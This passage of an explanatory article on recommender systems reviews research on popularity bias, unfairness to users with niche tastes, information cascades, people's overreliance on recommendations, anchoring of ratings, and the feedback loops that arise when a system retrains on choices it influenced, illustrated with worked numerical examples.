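| Douban | 0.0440 | 0.0456 | 0.0116 | 0.0186 |
| Globo | 0.1709 | 0.1682 | 0.0028 | 0.0256 |

Accuracy on the ordinary test also rose on two further datasets, so Globo was the only one of five where it fell. The most informative results come from two small datasets, Yahoo music and Coat shopping, in which users rated randomly chosen items, so popularity could not influence which items they saw. The penalty raised accuracy from 0.6672 to 0.6792 on Yahoo music and from 0.5551 to 0.5871 on Coat shopping. These gains are modest, but they suggest the plain model gave popularity more weight than people's tastes justified.

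A heavier penalty eventually made the predictions worse. Lin and colleagues argue that this happens because popularity also carries information about an item's quality or appeal, so they aim to remove only the amplification.

### Tastes that one list of numbers cannot hold

Other people's tastes also limit a personal list through the combinations of items they tend to like. Guo, Krauth and colleagues (2021), in *The Stereotyping Problem in Collaboratively Filtered Recommender Systems*, studied people who like two things that rarely go together. If most listeners who enjoy opera dislike metal, fitting the data pushes the numbers for opera and metal far apart. The single list of numbers representing someone who loves both genres then cannot be close to both.

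A set of K items is jointly accessible if some possible values of the numbers representing a user would make those items the top K recommendations. A system satisfies joint accessibility if every set of K items is jointly accessible. This is a weak requirement, since each set only has to be one the model could recommend to some possible user.

Each possible set of K items can be plotted as a point by adding up the items' number lists. The convex hull of these points is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all, like a rubber band stretched around nails. Guo and colleagues prove that a set is accessible exactly when its point is a corner of the hull.

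Their example has four items with two numbers each. The music genres are added here for illustration.

| | Numbers | Score for a user at (−1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Opera | (2, 4) | 10 |
| Folk | (−2, 2) | 8 |
| Metal | (−3, −1) | 0 |
| Techno | (3, −3) | −12 |

Each item can come first for someone. The six pairs have these sums:

- opera and folk (0, 6)
- opera and techno (5, 1)
- folk and metal (−5, 1)
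- metal and techno (0, −4)
- opera and metal (−1, 3)
- folk and techno (1, −1)

The first four sums are the corners of a tilted square. The opera-metal and folk-techno sums lie inside it, so no user numbers can rank either of those pairs first. The last column of the table shows the scores when the system represents an opera and metal fan by adding the two items' numbers together. Folk scores 8 and metal scores 0, so the system recommends opera and folk.

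Guo and colleagues tested how much this matters by simulating users whose true tastes they knew. In one simulation, they gave each of 69,878 users two separate interests and trained an ordinary matrix factorization model on a sample of the ratings. Of the 79,800 possible pairs among 400 popular items, the model recommended 35.7% as the top two items for at least one user, while recommendations based on true tastes would have covered 53.5%. The model recommended the most similar pairs more than ten times as often as the least similar, but the difference was slight when recommendations were based on true tastes.

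In another simulation, 20% of users liked a minority topic that nobody else liked, and each of them also liked one of four majority topics. Based on their true tastes, about 45% of their top-two recommendations should have come from the minority topic, and 30% of their pairs should have mixed topics. The trained model drew over 99% of their recommendations from the minority topic and never recommended a mixed pair. These users were rarely shown popular items they liked, which is the reverse of popularity bias. The cause is similar, though, because the majority's ratings determined where the model placed the items.

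On real ratings from MovieLens, the model recommended only 8.1% of the possible pairs, although it recommended 89% of the 400 films to somebody. Those users' true tastes are unknown, so it is unclear how many of the missing pairs anyone wanted. In the simulation, longer lists of numbers did not help much either, even at 128 numbers per user. With 64 numbers, Guo and colleagues could usually construct a user list that put a given pair at the top, but standard training did not find such lists for the users who needed them. Larger models therefore seem to be limited more by training than by geometry.

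Their repair gives each user several lists of numbers and scores an item by whichever list suits it best:

score(user, item) = the largest of u₁ · v, u₂ · v, …, uₘ · v

where v is the item's list and each dot stands for the usual multiplying and summing. If the opera and metal fan has one list at (2, 4) and another at (−3, −1), opera scores 20, metal 10, folk 4 and techno −6. The low score that metal gets from the opera list no longer counts against it. Guo and colleagues prove that if every item can come first for someone, and each user has at least K lists, then every set of K items is jointly accessible. A guarantee for a list of ten recommendations would thus need ten lists per user. They did not train such a model themselves, so their evidence for the repair is the proof and the comparison with true tastes.

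### Which users get the worse lists

Researchers running a simulation can create a minority whose tastes the model handles badly. When they use real ratings, they have to identify such people from the data, usually by how popular each person's past choices were.

Abdollahpouri, Burke and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, sorted 6,040 MovieLens users by how many of the films they had rated, as a share, were among the most popular fifth of films. For the bottom 20% of users, the niche group, more than half of the films they had rated were outside that fifth. For the top 20%, popular films made up over 85% of the average user's rated films. Several collaborative filtering methods, tuned to similar overall accuracy, recommended a higher share of popular films to every group than its members had rated, and the increase was largest for the niche group.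 *Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (2020) found that a method based on similar items drew almost 100% of its recommendations from the most popular category, even for users with the most niche tastes in their past ratings.

The 2019 study mainly measured the percentage rise in average popularity from the items in users' records to the items in their recommendations. This measure somewhat exaggerates the contrast between groups, because niche users start from a lower average. An increase of 10 is a 100% rise for a user who starts at 10, but only 25% for one who starts at 40. It also doesn't show whether niche users liked their recommendations less.

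Kowald, Schedl and Lex (2019), in *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation*, repeated the analysis with 3,000 users of the music site Last.fm and also measured the accuracy of the predictions. The rise in popularity did not differ clearly between the groups. Under all four personalised methods, predictions were least accurate for the listeners with the least mainstream tastes. The middle group received the most accurate predictions, probably because its members had listened to more artists and so gave the system more to learn from. Under the most accurate method, the average error on a scale of 0 to 1,000 was 38.5 for the least mainstream group, 30.6 for the middle group and 37.3 for the most mainstream.

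*Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain* (Kowald, 2025), a summary of this line of work, compares three groups of 1,000 users in each of three datasets. The results are for a method based on similar users. Error is the average gap between predicted and actual ratings, and lift is the relative rise in popularity.

| | Films, scale 1–5 | Anime, scale 1–10 | Music, scale 1–1,000 |
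|---|---|---|---|
| Error, low interest in popular items | 0.80 | 1.37 | 54.3 |
| Error, medium interest | 0.75 | 1.34 | 46.8 |
| Error, high interest | 0.72 | 1.31 | 49.8 |
| Lift, low interest | 64% | 74% | 52% |
| Lift, medium interest | 37% | 22% | 82% |
| Lift, high interest | 20% | 8% | 80% |

The group with little interest in popular items always has the largest error, and a version of matrix factorization gave the same result. But the gaps are often small. For films, the low and high groups differ by 0.08 of a star, which few people would notice in a single prediction. The lift differs far more between the groups for films and anime. For music the pattern reverses, which Kowald attributes to repeat listening, because the measure counts each artist once, however often the person plays them.

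Many users with niche tastes leave a lot of data, so a lack of data may not fully explain why niche users would get worse predictions. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (Liu, Weis and colleagues, 2025) examined location check-ins, business reviews and book reviews, and classed users as niche if the average popularity of their items was below the median. Niche users with above-median activity made up about a quarter of all users and supplied 38% to 45% of the interactions.

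Liu and colleagues then trained a model on a random fifth of users, added data from one group at a time, and measured how recommendations changed for the original users. Data from highly active niche users improved the overall results the most in all three datasets. For niche users, who often get worse recommendations than other users, this data was the most useful in two datasets and the second most useful in the third.

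Some users with niche tastes may leave a service. In *Stay or Stray*, Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analysed about 410 million interactions from a large commercial music service. Close to half of the listeners who mostly chose less popular tracks went 30 days without using it, compared with about a quarter of those who mostly chose popular ones. Listeners who left had also tended to click on items further down their recommendation lists, which is consistent with the top items not suiting them. But this is only a correlation, and people with niche tastes may use several services or listen less regularly, whatever this one recommends. When listeners leave, they also change the data used for later training, which is part of the feedback loop.

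Commercial services do not necessarily share the flaws of the methods in these studies. *Exploring Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation Models and Commercial Steaming Services* (2022) fed simulated users' tastes into Spotify, Amazon Music and YouTube Music. By one measure of popularity, all three recommended slightly less popular music than the users' own. By another, Spotify and Amazon Music showed no bias and YouTube Music slightly favoured popular tracks. For users with the least mainstream tastes, average popularity on YouTube Music rose from 52.8 to 58.0, but this difference could be due to chance. The experiment therefore found no good evidence that any of the three pushed a particular group toward hits, though simulated accounts cannot show how real listeners with years of history fare.

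### Popularity that matches the user's taste

Many people like popular things, and a list of hits serves them well. In the joke ratings described earlier, the crowd accurately predicted the taste of plenty of people. Popularity bias, as defined here, is a mismatch between recommendations and the user's own taste, so a system can err by recommending too many popular items or too few. Recommending obscure films to someone who enjoys blockbusters is also a failure of personalisation.

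*Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues, 2026) builds a measure on this idea. It sorts a user's recommendations by popularity and takes the midpoint. If the list matches the user's taste for popularity, half of the user's past choices should be less popular than that midpoint. If 80% are, the list is too popular for this user, and if only 20% are, it is too obscure. The measure repeats this comparison at several other points in the list and averages the squared gaps between the expected and actual shares, so a score of zero means a perfect match.

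Popularity is compared at several points because averages can hide a mismatch. Suppose half of a user's past choices are big hits, half are obscure, and every recommendation is moderately popular. The average popularity of the choices and the recommendations could be the same. If the two distributions matched, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the user's past choices would be less popular than the four points checked. Instead, 50% are less popular at each point. The gaps are 30, 10, 10 and 30 percentage points, which give a mean squared error of 0.05.

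Schirmer and colleagues applied the measure to a transformer that predicts a user's next choice from past ones, using check-ins in Tokyo, beer ratings and two sets of MovieLens ratings. On the check-ins, the popularity of the recommendations matched that of users' past choices well on average. On the other three datasets, the recommendations were slightly less popular than the average user's past choices. Only about 45% of users' past choices were less popular than the midpoint of the recommendations. The recommendations were also too concentrated in the middle of the popularity range, with too few of the most popular items.

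This seems to contradict the earlier MovieLens studies, in which every personalised method recommended films that were too popular. However, those studies used different models and looked at only the top ten recommendations, while Schirmer and colleagues looked at the top 100, which reaches further into the catalogue. Whether recommendations are too popular or not popular enough evidently depends on the model and on how much of the ranking one examines.

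Pushing everyone toward less popular items can make things worse. Schirmer and colleagues tested this by adjusting the transformer's internal states. They fed it 5,000 artificial histories made of very popular items and 5,000 made of very unpopular ones, then calculated the difference between its average internal states for the two sets. By shifting the internal states along the direction of that difference, they could make recommendations more or less popular without retraining the model.

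Shifting every user by the same amount toward unpopular items raised the mismatch by 143% on the check-in data and 106% on the smaller MovieLens set, but lowered it by 10% on the larger one. A second method estimated each user's own mismatch from the model's internal numbers and shifted each user accordingly, some toward popular items and some away from them. This reduced the mismatch on all four datasets, by 4% to 16%, while the overall popularity of recommendations barely changed. Both methods were allowed to reduce accuracy by at most 10%.

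Matching a user's mix of popular and obscure items more closely can reduce accuracy, even when the system has perfect information about the user. For the listener with 20 hits and 300 obscure tracks, a list of ten hits has a 35% chance of containing the next play. A list of seven hits and three obscure tracks matches the listener's 70–30 split of plays but has about a 25% chance. Whether the listener would prefer the second list depends on how much they value finding obscure music, which accuracy at predicting the next play does not measure.

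The match also depends on how well a user's history reflects their tastes. A listener who has been shown mostly hits may appear to want them. A list can also have the right mix of popular and obscure titles but still contain the wrong ones. If the service replaced the crime drama in Cleo's recommendations with an equally obscure cookery show, her mismatch score would stay the same.

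## How people respond to popularity and to recommendations

A badly chosen list does Cleo no harm if she ignores it, so a recommendation system's effect depends on how readily people follow it. It also depends on how readily they copy each other, because many services show download counts, star ratings or bestseller labels beside their suggestions. Copying other people is often sensible, but it can go wrong even when everyone reasons perfectly, which is what the simplest model of the problem assumes.

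### How sensible people come to copy a wrong choice

Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dev and a long line of other shoppers each want whichever of two phone chargers lasts longer. Each has done private research, which identifies the better charger with probability p = 0.7. They buy one at a time. Each can see what everyone before them bought, but not the results of those people's research or how long their chargers lasted.

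Ana buys the charger her research favours, so Ben can work out her result from her purchase. If his own result agrees, he buys the same one. If it disagrees, the two results cancel out and he flips a coin.

Now suppose Ana and Ben bought the same charger and Cleo's research favours the other. Her result cancels Ana's, which leaves Ben's purchase. It is weaker evidence than Ana's, since he may have flipped a coin, but he is still more likely to match Ana if her charger is the better one, with probability (1 + p)/2 = 0.85, than if it is the worse one, with probability (2 − p)/2 = 0.65. The odds that Ana and Ben are right are therefore 0.85 to 0.65, or a probability of about 57%, so Cleo buys their charger despite her own research.

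Cleo would have bought that charger whatever she had found in her research, so Dev learns nothing new from her purchase. He faces the same evidence as she did and makes the same choice, and so does everyone after him. This is an information cascade, described in separate 1992 papers by Banerjee and by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch.

The chance that the group settles on the worse charger follows from what Ana and Ben can do:

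- Both buy the better charger, with probability p(1 + p)/2 = 0.595.
- Both buy the worse charger, with probability (1 − p)(2 − p)/2 = 0.195.
- They buy different chargers, with probability p(1 − p) = 0.21.

If they buy different chargers, their results cancel, and Cleo is in the position Ana started from. The process repeats until two people in a pair agree. The probability of a wrong cascade is therefore 0.195 / (1 − 0.21), or in general

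(1 − p)(2 − p) / (2(1 − p + p²))

which is about 25% at p = 0.7.

| Accuracy of each person's research | Chance of error when choosing alone | Chance of a wrong cascade | Chance of error if 11 people take a majority vote on their research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40% | 37% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 25% | 8% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 6% | 0.03% |

Someone who joins the line late does a little better than someone who chooses alone, so copying helps the average shopper. But shoppers would do better still if they pooled their research. By the fourth person, about 96% of groups are in a cascade, in which everyone copies earlier buyers whatever their own research suggests. In a wrong cascade, seven out of ten later shoppers have research that favours the better charger, but none of them buys it. A thousand identical purchases may reflect only two people's research, so the Condorcet jury theorem, which assumes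 independent votes, doesn't apply.

### When a wrong choice corrects itself

The derivation assumes that everyone wants the same thing, that everyone's research is equally accurate, and that each shopper reasons correctly and trusts the others to do so. It also assumes that shoppers can see only what others bought, and that both chargers are equally easy to find.

Relaxing some of these assumptions makes wrong cascades fragile. Suppose a magazine publishes a test that favours the other charger but is only as reliable as one shopper's research. The evidence is then close enough that the next shopper relies on their own research again. If a few people have strong enough evidence to outweigh any crowd, one of them will eventually break a wrong cascade and give later shoppers a reason to think again. People also have less reason to copy each other when their tastes differ, because another person's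 purchase then shows what suits that person.

People also give more weight to their own judgement than they should according to the theory. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) reanalysed six experiments in which an inferior option had a head start in popularity. One of them, by Goeree and colleagues, closely follows the cascade model. Groups of 20 or 40 people guessed in turn which of two urns a computer was drawing balls from. Each person saw one private draw and all the earlier guesses. Earlier guesses influenced people, but too weakly for wrong guesses to keep spreading.

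According to Van de Rijt, for an inferior option to hold its lead, the probability that the next person chooses it must be at least as high as the share of earlier people who chose it. Suppose 15% of people would choose option A if they knew nothing about others' choices, but by chance 95% of an early group chose it. If the next group gives equal weight to its own inclination and to the earlier choices, 55% choose A. If the groups are the same size, A's share of all choices is then 75%, and 45% of the following group choose it.

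If the calculation is continued, the later groups choose A about 40%, 37%, 35% and 33% of the time. The better option leads the running total only after the seventh group. The crowd corrects itself, but in the meantime many people choose A who otherwise would not have. Giving the crowd a larger fixed weight slows the recovery without preventing it. For A to stay ahead permanently, people would have to exaggerate the majority, for instance by choosing A 90% of the time when 80% of earlier people had.

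In the psychologist Solomon Asch's famous conformity experiments from the 1950s, people matched the length of a line after hearing actors all give the same wrong answer. They agreed with the actors 37% of the time, but this fell to 9% when one person in the group gave the right answer. Van de Rijt ran a new experiment with longer sequences of choices, and the superior option gained a stable lead in every trial.

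Two features of this argument limit how far it applies to recommendation systems. Van de Rijt defines the superior option as the one that at least half of people would choose without social information. Self-correction therefore restores the majority's own preference, which may be wrong for a user in the minority. The argument also assumes that unpopular options remain as easy to find as popular ones, but a ranked list puts the popular ones at the top, where people are more likely to look.

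### The same songs in parallel worlds

With real products, nobody can rerun history to see whether a hit would succeed again. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a music website, Music Lab, to run several histories in parallel. The 14,341 participants, mostly recruited through a website for teenagers, could play any of 48 songs by unknown bands, rate it from one to five stars, and download it.

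The site randomly assigned some participants to an independent group that saw only the names of bands and songs. It assigned each of the others to one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero. In one experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In another, participants in the eight worlds saw the songs in a single column from most to least downloaded, while the independent group saw a column in random order.

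Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient. For S songs with market shares m₁, m₂ and so on, it is

G = Σ |mᵢ − mⱼ| / (2S)

where the sum covers every ordered pair of songs. It is 0 when all songs have equal shares and approaches 1 when a single song in a large set takes everything. For example, four songs with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% have a Gini coefficient of 0.45. To measure unpredictability, they took the difference in a song's market share between each pair of worlds, averaged these differences, and then averaged the results over all songs. A song with shares of 10%, 6% and 2% in three worlds scores about 5.3 percentage points. For the independent group, they repeatedly split the participants into two halves at random and compared the halves.

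In both experiments, the songs' success was more unequal in all eight social worlds than in the independent group, and it was also less predictable. Both effects were larger when the songs appeared in order of downloads. Salganik and colleagues describe the ordered list as a stronger social signal, but part of the increase may come from the songs' positions in the list. This distinction matters little for recommendation systems, since they usually change the order too.

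With the independent group's downloads as the measure of quality, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. A middling song could be a hit in one world and fail in another, even though the participants and songs were equivalent.

The earlier account of pooling assumed that everyone picks what they like best. If people also respond to popularity counts, the most common choice in the log may depend partly on who happened to arrive early, and may not be what most people would have chosen on their own.

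Salganik and Watts then tested what happens when the popularity information is false. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), 12,207 participants used a similar site, and in some worlds the researchers inverted the ranking, giving the most popular song the download count of the least popular one, and so on through the list. For most songs the false popularity became real, as songs with inflated counts were downloaded more and songs with deflated counts less. But the very best songs recovered their popularity over time.

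Participants in the inverted worlds also downloaded fewer songs overall. This result is the closest to a loss of utility, because people could hear a song before deciding whether to download it. When the counts led them to worse songs, they apparently found fewer they wanted to keep. But downloads were free, so the drop doesn't measure how much anyone minded.

Salganik and Watts stressed that false beliefs can be self-fulfilling, whereas van de Rijt, who reanalysed the same data, stressed that popularity recovered. By the end of the experiment, much of the gap between popularity and quality had closed, and it still seemed to be closing. Both can be true, because a false ranking can mislead thousands of people before it fades. Which matters more depends on how long people keep choosing from the same items. A false ranking is more of a problem for a news story, which has only a few hours to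 recover from a bad start, than for a song, which may remain on sale for decades.

### When the ratings come from people with other tastes

Neither Music Lab experiment could measure how much each participant gained or lost. *Beyond the Stars* (Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto, 2025) also used parallel markets but attached money to the choices. Participants recruited online could take a safe payment or choose one of two celebrity quizzes that paid for correct answers. In some markets, one quiz was easier for everybody. In others, one quiz suited people under 30 and the other people over 50, and the researchers recruited nobody in between.

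Each market with ratings had 30 participants, half young and half old, who arrived in random order. They saw each quiz's average star rating and number of ratings. The experiment included 14 such markets for each type of quiz, plus comparison groups without ratings.

Their model starts with how much a rational person should trust a rating:

expected quality = w × average rating + (1 − w) × what the person expected beforehand, where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

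In this formula, n is the number of ratings, σ² is how much individual ratings vary, and τ² is how unsure the person was before seeing any ratings. If a person expects 3 stars, with τ² = 0.25 and σ² = 1, one five-star rating raises the expectation to 3.4, and ten raise it to about 4.4.

The formula works when everybody agrees on what is good. Suppose instead that one quiz is worth 4 to young people and 2 to old people, and the other is worth 2 to young people and 4 to old people. If equal numbers of young and old people have rated each quiz, both average 3, and the ratings don't help anyone choose between them. If four young people and one old person have rated each, the averages are 3.6 and 2.4. An old participant who picks the higher-rated quiz then gets 2 instead of 4.

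The results were in line with the model. Ratings significantly raised earnings when one quiz was easier for everyone, mainly because more people picked the easier quiz. When the best quiz depended on age, ratings had no effect on average earnings. The age mix of the first 15 participants affected which quiz later participants chose, so who happened to arrive first could lead a market to favour the quiz that suited one age group.

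People followed the ratings in both kinds of market. Among those who took a quiz, 70.5% chose the one with the higher average rating. Across all versions of the experiment, those who did earned 25.5% more than those who went against the ratings, but this comparison is not randomised and includes the markets where ratings were helpful.

Bohren and colleagues also tried showing each age group's ratings separately, which raised earnings in the markets where tastes differed. Replacing the ratings with a personal recommendation also raised earnings there. The recommendation was based on predicted earnings given the person's age, gender, confidence and attitude to risk. Participants were evidently willing to follow whatever guidance they got, and their earnings depended on whether that guidance suited them.

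Half the participants were young and half were old, so ratings that leaned toward one group helped about as many people as they hurt, and the average stayed flat. In a market with 80% young participants, ratings would usually lean toward the young quiz. The average might then rise while old participants did worse, but the experiment did not test unequal groups.

### Following a recommendation for a worse product

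A recommendation names a specific option, unlike popularity counts, which leave the decision to the reader. In *Algorithm Overdependence*, Banker and Khetani (2019) tested how far people would follow a recommendation when the recommended product was visibly worse. They asked 157 students to choose among six portable chargers. Two of them each had an inferior version that was identical except that it cost more or held less charge. Choosing one of these dominated options was a mistake by the strictest definition.

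Some participants answered questions about their phone use and travel, then watched a waiting screen while a system appeared to work out personal recommendations. The researchers had actually chosen at random whether to recommend the two better chargers or their two inferior counterparts. A third group saw no recommendations.

| | Inferior twins recommended | Better versions recommended | No recommendation |
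|---|---|---|---|
| 157 students | 49% chose a dominated charger | 8.3% | 9.1% |
| 533 online participants | 45% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

The second row comes from a later experiment that also varied the difficulty of the comparison. Participants saw either nine attributes for each charger or only two. Those who saw nine took almost twice as long to choose (80 seconds against 42), but the pattern was the same in both groups, so reluctance to read long tables doesn't explain the result.

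In another experiment, 143 people chose a pair of headphones. All the pairs cost the same, so nobody could take a high price as a sign of quality. The researchers gave two randomly selected participants the headphones they had chosen, so the decision had real consequences. Again, 32% chose the dominated pair when the system recommended it, compared with 2.9% when it recommended the better pair.

Some of these participants chose a pair before seeing any recommendation. Among those who later saw the worse pair recommended, 77% had first chosen the better pair, but only 60% stuck with it. Those who switched had the relevant facts in front of them and had used them correctly a moment earlier, so failing to notice the better pair cannot explain the change.

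In all these experiments, the researchers planted the bad recommendations. The results therefore measure how people respond to a bad recommendation, not how often a system that learns from users would make one. If such a system recommended a dominated charger to one shopper in a hundred, the extra 40 percentage points of compliance found among the students would lead to about four additional bad purchases per thousand shoppers. A system that learns from purchases may recommend dominated products fairly rarely, since few people choose them unprompted.

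The design also left little room for good recommendations to help, because more than 90% of people avoided the dominated chargers without assistance. With thousands of products and no table of attributes, unaided shoppers would presumably do worse and a good recommendation would help more.

Earlier research had mostly found the opposite problem. Banker and Khetani cite work showing that people reject algorithmic advice in hiring, legal and medical decisions even when it is better than their own judgement. They also cite a 2004 study by Fitzsimons and Lehmann, in which experts recommended a dominated product. People reacted against the advice and chose the better product 23% more often.

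One possible reconciliation is that people compare their own expertise with the adviser's. Banker and Khetani tested this with 120 students, who imagined having a persistent muscle injury and chose among five kinds of treatment. The system always recommended an ordinary doctor for $50 and a physiotherapist for $120. The researchers counted the physiotherapist as the inferior choice, partly because medical advice for continuing pain was to see a doctor and partly because only 4% of a separate group had picked one unprompted.

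Before seeing the recommendations, half the students compared every pair of treatments, which made them feel more knowledgeable. Among those who had not made the comparisons, 21% chose the physiotherapist when they believed the system was highly developed, compared with 4% when they believed it was an early prototype. Among those who had, the figures were 3% and 7%. These results fit the explanation, but the groups had only about 30 people each, and the evidence that preparation changed the effect was marginal (p = 0.071). Choosing a physiotherapist for a muscle injury is also less clearly a mistake than choosing a more expensive but otherwise identical charger.

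### What a recommendation adds beyond being seen

A recommendation could influence people simply by drawing their attention to something. It could also serve as evidence, because people may reasonably assume that the system has grounds for its choice. The difference matters for minority users, who can dismiss a poor suggestion if it only draws their attention, but may change their minds if they treat it as evidence.

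Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, separated the two effects on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but doesn't stream them. For each user, they took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and grouped them into sets of three with similar predictions. They randomly assigned one film from each set to a control group, one to an exposure group and one to a recommendation group.

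In regular surveys, users reported what rating they expected to give certain films and how sure they were. The surveys showed each film's title and poster but no predicted rating, so they drew attention to a film without recommending it. Only films in the recommendation group could appear among the "top picks" on the user's home page. The main analysis covers 1,006 users over about six months in 2021.

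The table gives the chance that a user watched a film for sets where at least one film had appeared in the survey or the top picks. The strict measure excludes ratings that might refer to an earlier viewing.

| | Control | Exposure only | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict measure | 1.2% | 1.4% | 3.2% |
| Any new rating counts as a viewing | 1.2% | 2.3% | 3.6% |

By the strict measure, nearly all of the effect came from the recommendation, although exposure alone accounted for almost half of it by the looser measure. The strict measure implies that, of the 250 films in each group, an average user watched about four in the recommendation group, two in the exposure group and slightly fewer than two in the control group.

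The comparison probably overstates the role of information somewhat, because some of the difference may come from longer or more convenient exposure. A top pick could stay on the home page over several visits, and users could click through to its details, whereas the survey showed a film only briefly.

The surveys provide more direct evidence. People were more likely to watch films they expected to like and less likely to watch films they were unsure about. On average, a recommendation did not make people more certain or bring their expectations closer to the site's prediction, but it did both for films they had been very uncertain about. Recommendations also led users to look into films, raising the chance that they opened a film's details page by 4.5 percentage points from a baseline of 1.2%. Exposure alone made no difference to that chance.

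The 2026 version of the study, Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues' *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations*, also concludes that information matters more than exposure, especially for less experienced consumers. People who know little about their options have good reason to trust a prediction, because films and music take time to try. As MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Hidden Side Effects of Recommendation Systems* points out, nobody can get back the time spent on a bad choice.

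But newcomers to a service tend to get lists of whatever most users choose. If inexperienced consumers are often new users, the people most open to recommendations may be getting the least personalised ones. Aridor and colleagues did not test this. They recruited only people who had already rated more than 100 films, so that the recommendations would be good.

### When disagreeing with the system feels costly

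People may also follow a recommendation they don't believe, because being wrong feels worse when they have gone against advice. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this for people such as doctors and judges, who choose between a safe action and a risky one.

In an example with invented costs, a doctor decides whether to order a test. An unnecessary test costs 1, and failing to test a patient who is ill costs 3. The doctor should skip the test if the probability of illness is at most

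1 / (1 + 3) = 25%

Now an algorithm recommends testing. If the doctor skips the test and the patient turns out to be ill, the doctor suffers an additional personal cost of 2, perhaps because of an investigation. The threshold falls to

1 / (1 + 3 + 2) ≈ 17%

Suppose the doctor puts the probability of illness at 20% after considering everything, including the recommendation. The expected loss is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 from skipping the test and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 from ordering it. Skipping is better, but the doctor follows the recommendation by default and orders the test, so their own knowledge doesn't affect the decision.

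McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons the additional cost might exist. Institutions may punish people who overrule an algorithm and turn out to be wrong. People may also treat the recommended action as a reference point, and they tend to feel losses from a reference point more strongly than equal gains. Only the second reason plausibly applies to someone choosing a film at home, because nobody will investigate the choice. The paper is theoretical, so it shows what such costs would do but not how large they are.

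The model also doesn't easily explain why people chose the dominated chargers. Its additional penalty arises only if going against the recommendation turns out to be a mistake. A shopper who is certain that two chargers are identical except for the price faces no such penalty for buying the cheaper one. The model fits the experiment only if the shopper has some doubt, perhaps suspecting that the system knows about a fault missing from the table. The headphone experiment offers some support for this. Participants who took the dominated recommendation were on average 69% confident in their choice, compared with 84% for the others.

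### How displayed ratings change people's own ratings

A predicted rating can influence people's opinion of an item even after they have tried it. This is an example of anchoring, in which people's estimates move toward a number they have just seen. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues asked in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* whether a system's predictions affect the preferences people report when they consume an item. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013) describes three laboratory experiments on this, two of them with television programmes. Participants saw a predicted rating, watched the programme and then rated it themselves, and their ratings moved toward the prediction. The effect depended on how reliable they believed the system to be, so it was more than an automatic response to seeing a number.

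The experiments don't show whether a high prediction made people enjoy a programme more or only led them to give it a higher score. An inflated prediction could raise utility if it increased their enjoyment. If it changed only the score, the viewer gained nothing and the system recorded a misleading rating.

In either case, anchoring makes the system look more accurate than it is. Suppose Cleo would have given the talent show 3 stars unprompted. The service predicts 4.5, and after watching the show she gives it 3.5. The prediction is then off by 1 star instead of 1.5, and the service stores the 3.5 as her own opinion.

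## What happens when a system retrains on choices it influenced

The system next retrains on Cleo's inflated rating of the talent show as it would on any other rating. One inflated rating has little effect, but a small influence on every choice can determine which option the system favours.

Take two options, A and B. Left to themselves, 55% of users would choose A and 45% would choose B. The system recommends whichever has more choices so far. The adoption rate, which is the share of choices in which a user takes an option from the recommended list, is 50%. Now suppose that several of the first users happen to prefer B, so B takes the lead and the system recommends it to everyone. Half of all choices follow the recommendation, and the other half split as they would have done anyway. B's share is then

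0.5 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 72.5%

B's lead grows, so the system keeps recommending it. If A had taken an early lead, the same arithmetic would have given A 77.5%. The same users can therefore produce opposite records, and an engineer who saw only one would conclude that most users clearly preferred the leader.

In general, if a share p of users prefers A and the adoption rate is r, B gets r + (1 − r)(1 − p) of the choices while it leads. It can keep its lead if this is more than half, which means

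r > (p − 0.5) / p

If 55% of users prefer A, the threshold is about 9%. It rises to 29% if 70% prefer A, and to 44% if 90% do. A system can therefore keep the less popular option in front even when most people ignore its advice, as long as the two options are fairly close in popularity.

B still has to get ahead first. *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2008) presents a model that includes this example as a case, and calculates how often that happens when the options start level and the system breaks ties at random. At an adoption rate of 50%, a one-choice lead for B eventually disappears with probability 0.275 / 0.725, or 38%, and otherwise lasts for good. For A, the probability is 0.225 / 0.775, or 29%. Combining these probabilities with each option's chance of moving ahead from a tie gives the last column of the table.

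| Adoption rate | B's share of choices while it leads | Chance that B ends up ahead for good |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47.8% | 0% |
| 10% | 50.5% | 5% |
| 20% | 56% | 29% |
| 50% | 72.5% | 44% |
| 80% | 89% | 48% |

Just above the threshold, B rarely wins. At high adoption rates, it wins about half the time, and users' tastes have little effect on the result.

The rule for recommending explains the apparent conflict with van de Rijt's finding that crowds tend to correct themselves. Van de Rijt argued that an inferior option could stay ahead permanently only if people exaggerated the majority. Here the system exaggerates it by giving 100% of its recommendations to an option that leads by 51% to 49%. If the system recommended each option in proportion to its share of past choices, the shares would drift back to 55% and 45% at any adoption rate below 100%, though slowly at high rates.

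Suppose the 55% and the 45% in the example are two groups with fixed tastes, and each person would be better off with their own group's option. If B is locked in, 27.5% of all choices are made by people who prefer A but take B. If A is locked in, 22.5% are made by people who prefer B but take A. Locking in B therefore leads to only five more bad choices per hundred than locking in A. Most of the loss occurs with either leader, because half of the users follow a single recommendation that ignores their tastes. Recommendations can't benefit anyone in this model, because everyone already knows both options.

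### More variety for each person, less for the group

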